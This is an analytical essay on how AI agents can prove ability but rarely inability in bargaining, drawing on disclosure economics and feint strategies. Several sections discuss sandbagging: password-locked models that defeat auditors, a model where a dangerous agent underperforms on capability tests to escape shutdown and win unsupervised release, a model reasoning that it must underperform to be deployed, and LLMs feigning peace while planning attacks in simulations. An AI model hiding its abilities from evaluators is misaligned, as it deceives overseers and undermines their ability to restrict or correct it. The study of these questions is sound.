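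With a number as small as 23, anyone can find by trial that 5⁹ leaves a remainder of 11 and 5⁶ leaves 8. No publicly known method can find the exponents in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

The proof assumes that no one learned the public number's exponent when it was produced, and that the prover has no fast way of finding exponents. The second assumption is a serious weakness in bargaining, because an agent with a secret fast method could give the same proof and then solve the problem. The proof therefore shows that the agent doesn't know one particular solution only by assuming that it can't find it. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 have made such assumptions harder to rely on.

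Proofs of ignorance also apply only to problems that the prover creates in this way, so an agent can't use them to show that it doesn't know an existing secret, such as a flaw in a rival's defences.

### What 300 failures prove

A rival that can't prove a universal claim can still collect evidence by testing. Suppose a tester draws 300 tasks at random, uses the model in one fixed way, and sees it fail every time. A model with a success rate of 1% would fail all 300 independent tasks with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. In general, after n failures and no successes, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

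A rate of 1% may still be too high for comfort if the agent can check its own answers and keep trying.

The calculation covers only the tester's procedure, and it assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in a conflict. Suppose a rival initially estimates a 50% chance that the agent is weak, a 40% chance that it is strong and will try, and a 10% chance that it is strong and will fail on purpose. After 300 failures, the rival can practically rule out a strong agent that was trying, so the chance that the agent is weak rises to 50/60, or about 83%. Another 3,000 failures would not change this estimate, because a weak agent and a strong one that fails on purpose would both produce them.

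To raise the estimate further, the rival has to distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that won't. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well experts can do this. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, although the team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious. A second team had to work out which models were hiding an ability.

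The second team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and accusing all three honest ones. It then had another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models on a few correct answers, and classified two of the five correctly, which was still worse than chance.

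Training was much better at bringing out hidden abilities than at identifying which models had hidden them. A single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

This confusion may not matter to a bargaining opponent, who wants to know what the agent could do in a conflict. An honest model that improves after one demonstration could do more than its first score indicated. If E includes training, the improved score counts towards a capability claim whether or not the model was sandbagging.

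The rival should be more concerned if the score doesn't improve. Training on other kinds of task did not reliably bring out the hidden abilities, so the tester needs a correct demonstration of the task in question, which it may not have if the task is to find an unknown flaw in a defence system. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform to serve their own goals. They tested too few models to estimate how often each method works, so the rival can't use the study to calculate the chance that an ability is still hidden.

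### Undisclosed models

Suppose an agent overcame all these difficulties and proved that no method could bring its disclosed model to the threshold. The other side still wouldn't know whether the agent has another model. A weight commitment fixes which model the proof is about, but it doesn't show that the agent has no others. To show that, the agent would have to account for every drive, server and business partner that might hold one.

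This doesn't affect a proof of ability. If one model succeeds, the agent has the ability no matter how many other models it owns.

Hiding a model is easier than hiding an army. At one byte per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 400 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary drive. Running the model takes much more hardware than storing it, so a rival might inspect the agent's data centres and estimate the largest model those centres could run. But the inspection would cover only the hardware the inspectors know about, and the agent could rent more after they leave.

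An agent might also be honest but wrong about what its own side can do. A company could send a weaker model to negotiate and hold a stronger one in reserve in case the talks fail, without telling the negotiator. The negotiator could then prove everything it knows about itself and still mislead the other side about the company's strength.

### Bounds that expire

An inability claim can also become false without any change in the model, because the set E grows as people invent new prompts, tools and training methods. In the audit by Taylor and colleagues, any upper bound based on the first 160 hours of testing would have been out of date as soon as the rules allowed training.

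Even a small risk of this kind adds up. If the chance that someone finds a method that breaks the bound is 5% each month, it is 46% over a year and 71% over two. The other side also has to estimate the monthly chance, which depends on research that hasn't happened yet.

The parties can make an inability claim more durable by narrowing it. For example, the claim "No method published before 1 December 2026 and costing less than $10 million brings this model to the threshold" stays true if someone publishes a better method after that date. But the narrower claim is less useful, because a rival planning for a conflict in 2028 needs to know what the agent will be able to do then.

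Proofs of ability can go out of date too, for instance if the agent loses access to the computers it used. The agent can reduce that risk by keeping its weights and buying its own hardware, but it can't control whether a stranger publishes a training method that makes its model stronger.

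## Why the strong can imitate the weak but not the reverse

Agents can often prove an ability but rarely an inability, so most of the evidence they can offer in bargaining shows that they are at least a certain strength. A strong agent can produce all the evidence of this kind that a weak one can, and more, so it can look weak by withholding the rest.

### Who can claim to be whom

Suppose there are four types of agent, with strengths 1 to 4, and four tests of increasing difficulty. An agent of strength k can pass only tests 1 to k. Each pass gives it a certificate that anyone can check, such as a solved problem with a proof that its own model solved it.

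| Type | Certificates it can show | Types it can claim to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 1 | 1 |
| 2 | at least 1, at least 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | at least 1, at least 2, at least 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | all four | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

In what Bergemann and colleagues call the verification order, type t can claim to be type s if t can pass every test that s can. For AI agents, they let t claim to be s if t can do everything s can do and could reproduce what s knows by blurring its own information. A thermometer that reads hundredths of a degree can pass for one that reads whole degrees by rounding, but a whole-degree thermometer can't supply the missing digits.

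The order is reflexive, so every type can claim to be itself, because it can pass every test it can pass. The order is also transitive, so if type 4 can pass every test type 3 can, and type 3 can pass every test type 2 can, then type 4 can pass every test type 2 can.

Imitation may not be transitive when people can doctor their evidence. Suppose a school wants to admit only students with an A or a B, and any student can raise the grade on a transcript by at most one step. A C student can pass for a B student, and a B student for an A student, but a C student can't pass for an A student. If the school admits everyone who shows at least a B, C students get in. If it requires an A, B students get in by doctoring their transcripts, but C students can't get in. So the school can admit exactly the students it wants only by using a rule under which some of them lie.

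This matters because economists usually rely on the revelation principle, which lets whoever designs a rule consider only rules under which agents do best by being honest. The idea that an agent's possible claims depend on its true type goes back to *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986), which worked out when the principle still holds. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) explains that it holds for all preferences exactly when the "can imitate" relation between types is reflexive and transitive. This is because it matters both whom an agent can imitate and whom those types can imitate in turn, as *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024) explains.

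Most theory of rule design assumes that an agent of any type can claim to be any other type. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, a bidder who values a painting at $100 can bid as if it were worth $50 or $200 to them. With four types there are 12 possible false claims, and a good rule has to make all of them unprofitable. The verification order leaves only six, all of them claims to be weaker than one is. A rule is therefore safe from false claims if it gives stronger agents at least as much as weaker ones, but if it gives weaker agents more, stronger agents will claim to be weak. Bergemann and colleagues analyse this problem for the permissions that companies grant to AI agents.

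An agent that falsely claims to be weak also keeps its strength. Bergemann and colleagues therefore require a rule to deter double deviations, in which an agent first misreports its type and then takes an action that its claimed type could not take. In bargaining, a type 4 agent that passes for type 1 can still fight with strength 4 if the talks fail.

### Why silence gives a weak agent away

Suppose that A is equally likely to be any of the four types, and that B concedes 10 points for each unit of A's expected strength. If A shows nothing and B learns nothing from that, B expects a strength of 2.5 and concedes 25 points. Type 3 would get 30 points by proving its strength and type 4 would get 40, so both prefer to show their certificates. B can work this out, so it should conclude that a silent A is type 1 or 2:

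| Types that stay silent | B's estimate of a silent A | Points for staying silent | Types that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 25 | 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 15 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | none |

Economists call this process unravelling. The rows are steps in B's reasoning, which B can complete before A has shown anything. At the end, B knows A's strength exactly, and type 1 hasn't had to prove anything. B has inferred an inability without a proof, because A's incentives imply that a silent A would fail tests 2, 3 and 4.

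Two economists each published this argument in 1981, using the example of a seller who knows more than the buyer. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined someone selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. A buyer who sees no label should assume the box is empty, and a buyer who reads "at least six apples" should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". B should likewise treat the certificate "at least 3" as a sign that A is exactly type 3.

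Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proved a general version by comparing averages. In the four-type example, each type can secure at least 10 points per unit of strength by showing its highest certificate, which no weaker type has. These guaranteed amounts are 10, 20, 30 and 40, which average 25. If B's estimates are right on average, its concessions also average 25. A type could get more than its guaranteed amount only if another got less, and no type has to accept less, so each gets exactly its guaranteed amount.

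Compared with when everyone stays silent, type 1 loses 15 points, type 2 loses 5, type 3 gains 5 and type 4 gains 15. The average doesn't change, because the example leaves out fighting. In the contest over 100 points, disclosure also prevented a fight.

### The same agents when weakness pays

Now suppose A belongs to an alliance that shares a cost, and B charges A 10 points for each unit of its expected strength. Every type wants to seem weak. Type 4 shows none of its certificates, since showing "at least 4" would raise its charge to 40 points. Types 2 and 3 have no reason to show theirs either. Type 1 would like to prove it is only type 1, but its only certificate is "at least 1", which every type can show.

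All four types therefore stay silent, B's estimate remains 2.5, and each type pays 25 points. Type 1 pays 15 more than its strength warrants and type 4 pays 15 less. Scepticism doesn't help B, because B should expect every type to stay silent.

B might try to do better by committing to its charges before A shows anything. But if it charges a stronger type more than a weaker one, the stronger type will claim to be the weaker one. The charges therefore can't rise with strength, although B wants them to be 10, 20, 30 and 40. If B wants to minimise the average squared error, its best choice under this restriction is to charge everyone 25, as it would have done without the commitment.

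Hart and colleagues study games with hard evidence in which every type wants the same thing, such as the lowest possible charge. They prove that the best rule the other side could promise in advance leads to the same result as making no promise. This holds under some further conditions, including that types slightly prefer to tell the whole truth when doing so leaves them no worse off. The proof relies on the fact that types with more evidence can be separated from types with less only if more evidence earns a better reward.

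If agents could show certificates of the form "at most this strong", the outcome would change, and the weakest would disclose first. Type 1 could show "at most 1" and pay 10 instead of 25, and type 2 could show "at most 2" and pay 20. B would then take a silent A to be type 3 or 4 and charge it 35, so type 3 would show "at most 3" and pay 30. Only type 4 would stay silent, and B would charge it 40 without needing proof of its strength.

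If "at most" certificates were the only kind, type 1 could show all four and type 4 could show only "at most 4". The weak could then imitate the strong but not the reverse. So who can imitate whom depends on the available evidence, not on strength itself. If both kinds of certificate existed, every type could prove its exact strength, and B would learn it whether A gained by seeming strong or weak. But an "at most" certificate is a proof of inability, and nobody knows how to produce one for large models.

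### What unravelling assumes

The four-type example assumes that every type has a certificate for its own level and can show it freely, that B knows A has it, that every type wants to seem strong, and that B reads silence sceptically. Any of these assumptions may be false in practice.

#### Missing certificates

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) says that full revelation requires that the sender "can prove any true claim". If the only test is the one for level 3, types 3 and 4 both pass it and get 35 points, while types 1 and 2 stay silent and get 15. Type 4 then has no way to show that it is stronger than type 3. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that several papers have found that full revelation can fail when some types lack a message that sets them apart. Similarly, when all the best AI models get full marks on a test, the strongest of them can't use it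 to show that it is stronger than the others.

The other side must also be able to understand the evidence. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who has contributed to research on ulcers. A patient might need four years of medical training to understand the contribution. The doctor could instead say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody could easily check that.

#### Costly certificates

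In the early 1980s, Jovanovic and Verrecchia showed that the cost of disclosure can stop unravelling. If showing a certificate costs 3 points, type 2 nets 17 by disclosing and would get 15 by hiding with type 1, so the agents still unravel completely. If it costs 7, type 2 nets 13 by disclosing, and the result depends on what B expects. If B assumes that a silent A is type 1, type 2 would get only 10 by staying silent, so it discloses and B's assumption is correct. If B assumes that a silent A is equally likely to be type 1 or 2, type 2 would get 15 by staying silent, so it stays silent and B's assumption is again correct.

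Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, therefore reject the common claim that disclosure costs always lead to some withholding. But when several outcomes are possible, they argue for the one with the most favorable interpretation of silence, which here is the one where types 1 and 2 both stay silent. They reason that those who stay silent could suggest this interpretation and it would be correct.

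The cost matters only relative to the gap between neighbouring types. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), the types are people whose information about a changing situation is more or less out of date. The older the information, the less difference another day makes, so the gaps shrink towards zero and any positive cost prevents full disclosure.

B may also not know how much disclosure would harm A. A strong agent that can't attach conditions to its disclosure might stay silent because its evidence would expose a weak point, as inspectors would have done in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example. B then can't be sure that silence means weakness. Bertomeu and colleagues built a model in which only the company knows its disclosure costs, and fitted it to managers' earnings forecasts. They estimated that the costs were high on average and varied widely.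 Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which a model with a single fixed cost would rule out.

#### Agents who may have no evidence

Milgrom assumes that the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back. He calls this assumption extreme, since it means the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". In 1985, Dye dropped the assumption and considered people who may have nothing to report.

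Hart and colleagues illustrate Dye's idea with a professor who negotiates a salary with a dean. The professor has a 50% chance of having no evidence of their worth, in which case their expected value is 60. They have a 25% chance of having good evidence, which makes their value 90, and a 25% chance of having bad evidence, which makes it 30. A professor with good evidence shows it and gets 90, while one with bad evidence pretends to have none. The dean can't tell this professor from one who really has none, so both get 50, the probability-weighted average of their values.

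In the four-type example, suppose that half of the agents of each type have no certificates, perhaps because nobody has tested them yet. Among the agents with certificates, types 3 and 4 show them. The silent group then consists of types 1 and 2 with certificates and all the agents without any. Its average strength is about 2.17, so each silent agent gets 21.7 points. Type 2 stays silent because it would get only 20 by disclosing, and type 1 stays silent because it would get only 10. Strong agents without certificates lose out. For example, a type 4 without a certificate gets 21.7 instead of 40.

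If fewer than a third of agents lack certificates, type 2 discloses again. Type 1 can still stay silent and pass as untested, and silence earns 14.6 points even when only a tenth of agents are untested. Bertomeu and colleagues treat missing evidence as a special case of costly evidence, in which the cost of disclosure is either zero or infinite.

#### Agents who want different things

A certificate that impresses a rival may also alarm a regulator. Suppose that for each unit of strength they expect the agent to have, the rival concedes 10 points and the regulator imposes restrictions that take away 14. If both see the same certificates, the agent loses a net 4 points for each unit of strength it seems to have, so it is better off looking weak. Even a type 4 agent then shows the rival no certificate.

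A weak type can sometimes be identified if it wants something that the strong type doesn't. Hart and colleagues show this by changing their example to have two equally likely professors, one with no evidence and a value of 60, and one with bad evidence and a value of 30. The second would most like to earn 50, because a very high salary would bring unwelcome duties. Suppose the dean promises 30 to anyone who shows bad evidence and 75 to anyone who shows none. The second professor prefers 30 to 75, since 30 is closer to 50, and so reveals the bad evidence. But the promise must be binding, because otherwise the dean would be tempted to pay the first professor 60 instead of 75.

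#### How the other side responds to silence

If B doesn't think about why A is silent, it concedes 25 points to every silent agent. Types 1 and 2 then stay silent and get more than they would if B knew their strength. Milgrom notes that a buyer could also ignore all reports, leaving the seller no reason to make any. He sets this outcome aside because a buyer who received precise information would want to use it.

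The law sometimes forbids a sceptical reading of silence. In the United States, for example, a judge or jury may not hold a defendant's silence against them. Hart and colleagues argue that their result counts against this rule, because in their model the best policy draws the same conclusions from silence as a rational observer would. Their model leaves out other purposes the rule might serve.

Unravelling may also fail if B has too few possible actions. Suppose B can only yield or fight, and it yields whenever A's expected strength is at least 2.5. If all types stay silent, B yields to all of them, so type 4 gains nothing by proving its strength and type 1 does as well as type 4. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies cases like this, in which the sender can withhold some information because the receiver has a limited number of possible actions.

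B may not have time to check everything either. In another of Milgrom's models, a seller has many pieces of data but the buyer can take in only k of them. The seller shows the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. If B can check only ten of an agent's hundred test results, it should expect the agent to show its ten best.

### Agents with different specialities

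Real agents don't always differ along a single scale. Suppose one agent can break codes, another can pilot drones, a third can do both and a fourth can do neither. The third can claim to be any of the four, and the fourth can claim only to be itself. Neither the codebreaker nor the pilot can claim to be the other, so the verification order doesn't rank them. Of the 12 possible false claims, the agents can make only five.

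Breaking a code in front of B doesn't prove that the codebreaker can't pilot drones, because an agent with both abilities could break the code too. The demonstration would prove this only if B knew that no agent has both. For example, if both tasks need all of A's processors at the same moment, a proof that the processors are busy breaking a code is also a proof that they aren't piloting drones. An "at least" certificate can then serve as an "at most" certificate, but only if A has no other processors, which A also can't easily prove.

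A more dangerous agent can also lack an ability that a less dangerous one has. A machine built only for breaking codes might be more dangerous in a conflict than a general-purpose assistant, yet unable to hold a simple conversation. The assistant could then prove that it isn't the codebreaking machine by chatting with B. This proof would stop working as soon as the machine's owner connected it to a cheap chatbot. Because agents can easily add tools and helpers, a strong team can usually acquire the minor abilities it needs to pass for a weak one.

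A weak agent can also pass for a stronger one by faking certificates. Most models of evidence treat this as impossible, but Perez-Richet and Skreta study evidence that people can falsify at some loss to themselves, such as the addresses some families invent to get a child into a popular school. If type 1 loses 12 points by faking the certificate "at least 4", and B believes it, type 1 ends up with 28 points instead of 10. B can then no longer assume that the certificate is genuine. If faking it means losing more than 30 points, doing so is never worthwhile, and the certificate is as good as an unforgeable one.

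### Can a strong agent make a weak agent's mistakes?

The verification order is based only on tests that an agent can pass. To expose a strong agent posing as a weak one, an evaluator can also look at how it fails. A real type 1 agent makes particular mistakes, and it may regularly get easy questions right and harder ones wrong. A strong agent that answers wrongly at random would not match this pattern.

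Suppose B gives A a test on which a real type 1 agent always shows the expected mistakes, while each stronger type reproduces them 80% of the time. If A shows the expected mistakes, B's estimate of A's strength falls only from 2.5 to about 2.4. After ten such results, the estimate would be about 1.5 if each imitation attempt succeeds or fails independently. In the alliance example, a real type 1 agent would then give up about 15 points instead of 25. So a weak agent can gather some evidence of its weakness if strong agents imitate weak ones imperfectly.

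Independence is unlikely, though, because an agent that has found a good way to imitate type 1 can use it on every test. The best way is to run a real type 1 model and submit its answers, which contain the right mistakes because a weak model made them. A strong agent usually has enough compute to run a weak model, and many weak models are public. The imitation is more likely to fail if the weak model is secret or if B's tests examine more than the answers.

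Bergemann and colleagues suggest that one technique could rule out some false claims of weakness. It adds a small amount of random noise to a model to bring out abilities the model may be hiding. But the tester needs access to the model's internals, and the technique wouldn't expose an agent that had handed over a different model that really was weak.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the theory to repeated dealings with agents whose abilities change, and separates verification from monitoring. Verification limits what an agent can claim, while monitoring produces evidence about what the agent is or does, whether or not the agent offers any. For example, B might measure how much electricity A's data centre uses. If it uses far more than a type 1 agent would need, B has reason to doubt that A is type 1, however convincing A's mistakes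 are. If it uses little, A may still be a strong agent that has switched off most of its machines until B stops measuring.

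## When an agent gains by seeming weak

In the original contest over 100 points, a strong A gains nothing when B thinks it is weak. B offers A 30 points, so A fights and gets 60, which is what fighting was already worth to it. Hiding strength helps A only if B's opinion of A changes something else, such as how well B prepares, whether B attacks first, what B allows A to do, or how much help B thinks A needs.

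### Surprise in a later fight

Suppose B can give up 12 points to prepare for a fight, for example by searching its own software for flaws. A weak A wins with probability 0.4 whether or not B prepares. A strong A wins with probability 0.7 if B is prepared, as before, but with probability 0.9 if B is unprepared. A strong A that fights an unprepared B therefore expects 90 − 10 = 80 points, and B expects 10 − 10 = 0. B first decides whether to prepare and then makes an offer. A can see whether B has prepared, and either accepts the offer or attacks at once.

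A surprise attack is worth 80 points to a strong A. If A proves its strength, it loses the surprise, because B then gives up 12 points to prepare and so avoids conceding another 20. A then gets 70 points if the two sides evenly split the savings from avoiding a fight, or 60 if B makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A strong A therefore prefers to hide its strength.

If B thinks that A is equally likely to be weak or strong, these are its sensible choices:

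| B's choice | Weak A | Strong A | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay unprepared, offer 30 | accepts | fights and expects 80 | 35 |
| Stay unprepared, offer 80 | accepts | accepts | 20 |
| Prepare, offer 30 | accepts | fights and expects 60 | 45 − 12 = 33 |
| Prepare, offer 60 | accepts | accepts | 40 − 12 = 28 |

B's best choice is to stay unprepared and offer 30. Half the time A is strong, and B ends up in a fight where its expected payoff is zero.

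This result requires that preparing take between 10 and 20 points from B. If it took less than 10, B would prepare as a precaution. If it took more than 20, B wouldn't prepare even if it knew that A was strong. If it takes 12, B prepares once it thinks the chance that A is strong is above 60%.

Now suppose that a weak A could prove its weakness and always did. B would then know that an A without a proof was strong. It would offer 30 points to a weak A, and it would prepare and offer 60 to a strong one. B would expect ½ × 70 + ½ × 40 = 55 points before subtracting the 12 points it loses whenever it prepares. Since it would prepare only half the time, it would expect 49 points after that loss. Nobody would fight, and a strong A would get 60 points instead of 80.

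A weak A gets 30 points whether or not it proves its weakness, so it has no reason to prove it. B gains 14 points on average from the proofs, so it could give up to 28 points to each A that supplies one without losing overall. B's promise to do so would have to be binding, because after seeing the proof it would do better to keep the points. In this version of the contest, B rather than A is worse off when a weak A can't prove its weakness.

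An AI agent gains more by hiding some strengths than others. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long describe the same trade-off for states, which can reveal a secret military capability for political gain or conceal it to keep it effective in war. States are more likely to reveal a capability when they doubt that the adversary could counter it. An agent that knows of a flaw in B's software has good reason to hide that knowledge, since B could repair the flaw as soon as B learned of it. An agent that is stronger because it owns more processors than B loses much less by revealing them.

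### A strong side that asks for little

In the example above, the uninformed side makes the offer. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, studies a crisis in which the informed side makes the demand. His two players are A, which knows whether it is strong or weak, and B, which doesn't. They move in this order:

1. A demands a share of the prize.
2. B accepts, which ends the game, or rejects.
3. If B rejects, it decides whether to pay for extra mobilisation.
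4. They fight, both pay the costs of war, and the winner takes everything.

Slantchev assumes that B gains by mobilising against a strong A but loses by mobilising against a weak one. Let k be what B gives up to mobilise, s the amount by which mobilising lowers a strong A's chance of winning, and w the same amount for a weak A. B mobilises if it thinks the probability that A is strong exceeds (k − w) / (s − w). With the numbers from the 100-point contest, this threshold is (12 − 0) / (20 − 0) = 0.6.

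A large demand suggests that A is strong, so B mobilises if it rejects the demand. A strong A therefore wants B to think it is strong while they bargain but weak if they fight. Slantchev shows that this can lead to a "feint equilibrium", a stable pattern of play in which a strong A sometimes makes the same modest demand as a weak one.

Suppose B initially thinks there is a 75% chance that A is strong. With the 100-point numbers, Slantchev's formulas give this pattern:

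- A weak A demands 80 points, and B accepts.
- A strong A demands 80 half the time, and B accepts. The other half of the time it demands 92.
- B accepts a demand of 92 with probability 0.625. Otherwise it mobilises and fights.

A strong A that demands 92 expects 0.625 × 92 + 0.375 × 60 = 80 points, the same as it gets from the modest demand of 80, so it is willing to make either demand. A weak A would expect only 0.625 × 92 + 0.375 × 30, or about 69 points, from demanding 92, so it doesn't bluff. B accepts the modest demand because it can't do better by fighting. B thinks there is a 60% chance that an A demanding 80 is strong. Fighting unprepared would bring B nothing against a strong A and 50 points against a weak one, an average of 20, which is what it keeps by accepting.

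If B knew that A was weak, B would concede at most 50 points, but because B thinks A might be strong, A gets 80. So a weak A would not want to prove its weakness even if it could.

The strong A would do even better if it could prove its strength for free. B would then concede 92 points for certain, since mobilising and fighting would leave it with only 8. Slantchev's players can't do this and can signal strength only by making demands that risk war. If an AI agent makes the demand and has hard evidence of its strength, it would have no reason to feign weakness. In the earlier version, where B makes the offer, an agent with hard evidence still has a reason to hide its strength, because B keeps most or all of what the proof saves.

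A strong A sometimes makes the modest demand in the hope that B will reject it and enter the war unprepared. If B's acceptance would bring A less than fighting a fully prepared B, A makes the demand only when there is a chance of such a rejection. Slantchev finds that this tactic is more likely when the losses from fighting are small.

He also finds that a larger advantage from surprise makes feints rarer. Suppose a strong A wins against an unprepared B with probability 0.95 instead of 0.9. B then has more to lose from being unprepared, so it mobilises once it thinks A is more than 48% likely to be strong. The largest demand A can make without alarming B falls from 80 to about 76, and a strong A makes the modest demand 31% of the time instead of 50%.

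A second version of the model lets both sides choose how much effort to put into the war, and B fights harder the more confident it is that A is strong. Suppose that B and a strong A get equal results from equal spending, and that a weak A is too inefficient to fight back. A strong A then expects 25 points out of 100 from a war if B knows that A is strong, but 44 if B thinks A is equally likely to be strong or weak. Slantchev calls this the Sun Tzu principle, after the ancient Chinese writer's advice to pretend to be weak.

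### Why restraint is poor evidence of weakness

In the feint equilibrium, B should lower its estimate of the probability that A is strong after a modest demand, but only from 75% to 60%. If strong agents never made modest demands, the same demand would prove that A was weak. How much B learns from a modest demand therefore depends on how often strong agents make them.

Slantchev's historical example is China's entry into the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, as the United States decided whether to advance into North Korea, American officials concluded that China was unlikely to intervene, partly because they saw none of the preparations that a serious intervention would need. In late November they estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea, under orders to hide by day and stand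 still if an aircraft appeared. The UN offensive that began on 24 November collapsed under their counter-attack.

China would probably have preferred to stop the advance without a war, and showing its army might have achieved that. But doing so would also have exposed the troops to American air power and given the United States a reason to prepare better. The case doesn't show how often states feign weakness, and some historians think China wanted to fight anyway. Slantchev (2009) grants in the preprint of his article that war may already have been unavoidable by November, and that his account leaves out politics within both countries.

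The preprint also describes a danger for the side that hides its strength. Suppose a strong A has convinced B that A is weak. B then behaves boldly, which would normally be a sign that B is strong, but A can't rely on that sign because B may be bold only because A misled it. Both sides may then expect to win, and neither can reliably correct the other.

Concealment can also stop a side from asking useful questions. In July 1914, according to Fearon, the German chancellor Bethmann Hollweg didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he hid how firmly it supported Austria's plans against Serbia and avoided asking directly what Britain would do in a war. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

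Language models can reason about gaining by seeming weak. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival states. On each turn, a model announced an intention and then separately chose an action, which didn't have to match. The models sometimes announced peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. One wrote in its reasoning, "State Beta may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit".

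GPT-5.2 seemed passive in simulated crises without a deadline and won none of them against the other models. In crises with a deadline, it won 75% and was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. An opponent that judged it by its restraint when it had no deadline would have badly underestimated it. GPT-5.2 may simply have been responding to the deadline, though, rather than feigning restraint. The rules also encouraged deception by letting a model's actions differ from its announcements, and 21 games are too few to estimate how often a model would deceive in other settings.

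### Avoiding a preventive attack

An agent that is growing stronger may want to hide this from a rival that could attack it now. In Fearon's account, the rising side can't make a binding promise not to use its future strength, so the declining side may prefer to fight while its chances are better.

Suppose A and B divide 100 points in each of three rounds. If they fight, each side loses 10 points, and the winner takes all the points from that round onwards. A would win a fight with probability 0.4 in the first round and 0.7 after that. As in Fearon's model, A makes the demands, and B can accept or fight.

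If B attacks at once, it expects 0.6 × 300 − 10 = 170 points. If it waits until the second round, it expects only 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 points from a fight, so A will concede no more than that over the last two rounds. Even if A gives B all 100 points in the first round, B ends up with only 150, so it attacks at once. Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave B 180 points and A 120, because A expects only 0.4 × 300 − 10 = 110 from the war. But A would have to hand over 80 of B's points in the later rounds, when B could no longer force it to give up more than 50.

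Now suppose B doesn't expect A to grow. B then thinks that fighting in the second round would be worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 points, so A can keep the peace by conceding 60 points in the first round. A keeps 40 points in that round and 150 over the next two, a total of 190. By hiding its growth, A gets 80 points more than it would from the war.

A needs to hide its future strength, but seeming weak in the first round would make an attack more attractive to B. If A's chance of winning were already 0.7, an immediate attack would be worth only 80 points to B. A therefore does best if B thinks that A is strong now but will not get stronger. This can be hard to arrange, since some proofs of present strength also suggest growth. For example, an agent might deter an attack by proving that it can break codes, but provoke one by proving that it can train better versions of itself.

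If A really won't grow, it has no good way to prove this to B. Suppose B will see by the second round whether A has grown. B then attacks at once if it thinks the chance of growth is above two in three, whatever A concedes in the first round. If A was never going to grow, it gets 110 points from this war, but it would have got 130 from a peaceful deal if B had known the truth. To prevent the attack, A would have to prove that no future training method, tool or partner will make it stronger, and limits of that kind go out of date.

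*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to states that compete to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The essay argues that war is a significant risk before one of them succeeds, mainly because the leading state can't make believable promises about what it would do afterwards. The leading state would have a strong reason to hide how close it was to succeeding.

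### Looser restrictions

An agent may also want to look weak to the company that decides what it is allowed to do. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia et al., 2025) models an agent that takes a series of tests for dangerous abilities. Each answer earns a danger score, and the agent wants high scores because its goals are dangerous. If its running total reaches a limit, the company shuts it down or retrains it, and the agent loses what it has gained. Otherwise the company releases it, and it can pursue its goals without supervision for a further period.

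The agent's expected gain after the tests is its chance of surviving them, multiplied by the number of steps that follow and by what it gains from its favourite action at each step. In one of the paper's experiments, that action scores 78.4 on average and the agent takes 50 tests. If it can then act freely for 100 steps, passing is worth 7,840 points. Each extra percentage point of survival is therefore worth 78.4 points, the same as using the favourite action once. A longer period after the tests gives the agent even more reason to hold back during them.

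When Dyer and colleagues set the limit at 200 points, the best strategy was to switch early to the safest action, which scores only 2.4 on average. With a limit of 1,000, the agent used its preferred action for about five to ten steps before acting more cautiously. These are calculations for an ideal agent that knows the rules of the test and plans perfectly.

Experiments have found similar behaviour in language models, although researchers supplied the motive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a study in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. The model scored lower than it did without this warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This is better evidence of a motive than experiments that instruct a model to give wrong answers, which show only that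 it can follow the instruction. But it doesn't show that a model would develop such a goal, or learn about such a rule, without being told.

Bergemann and colleagues point out that selection could produce the same pattern, so an agent may not need to understand its situation. If developers retrain or remove the models they catch misbehaving, the remaining models will include those that misbehave only when nobody is checking.

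### Why a cap must not loosen as proven ability falls

Bergemann and colleagues also work out how a company should set permissions if agents can hide their ability. They note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have policies that tie the release of a model to its measured abilities.

A company with a purchasing agent illustrates their model. The right amount to spend on an order is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000, and only the agent can see what it is.

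- The agent's ability is the largest order it can handle.
- Its bias is how much more than the right amount it would like to spend.
- The company's cap is the most it allows the agent to spend on an order.

The agent spends the right amount plus its bias, unless its ability or the cap prevents it. The company's loss is the square of the difference between what the agent spends and the right amount.

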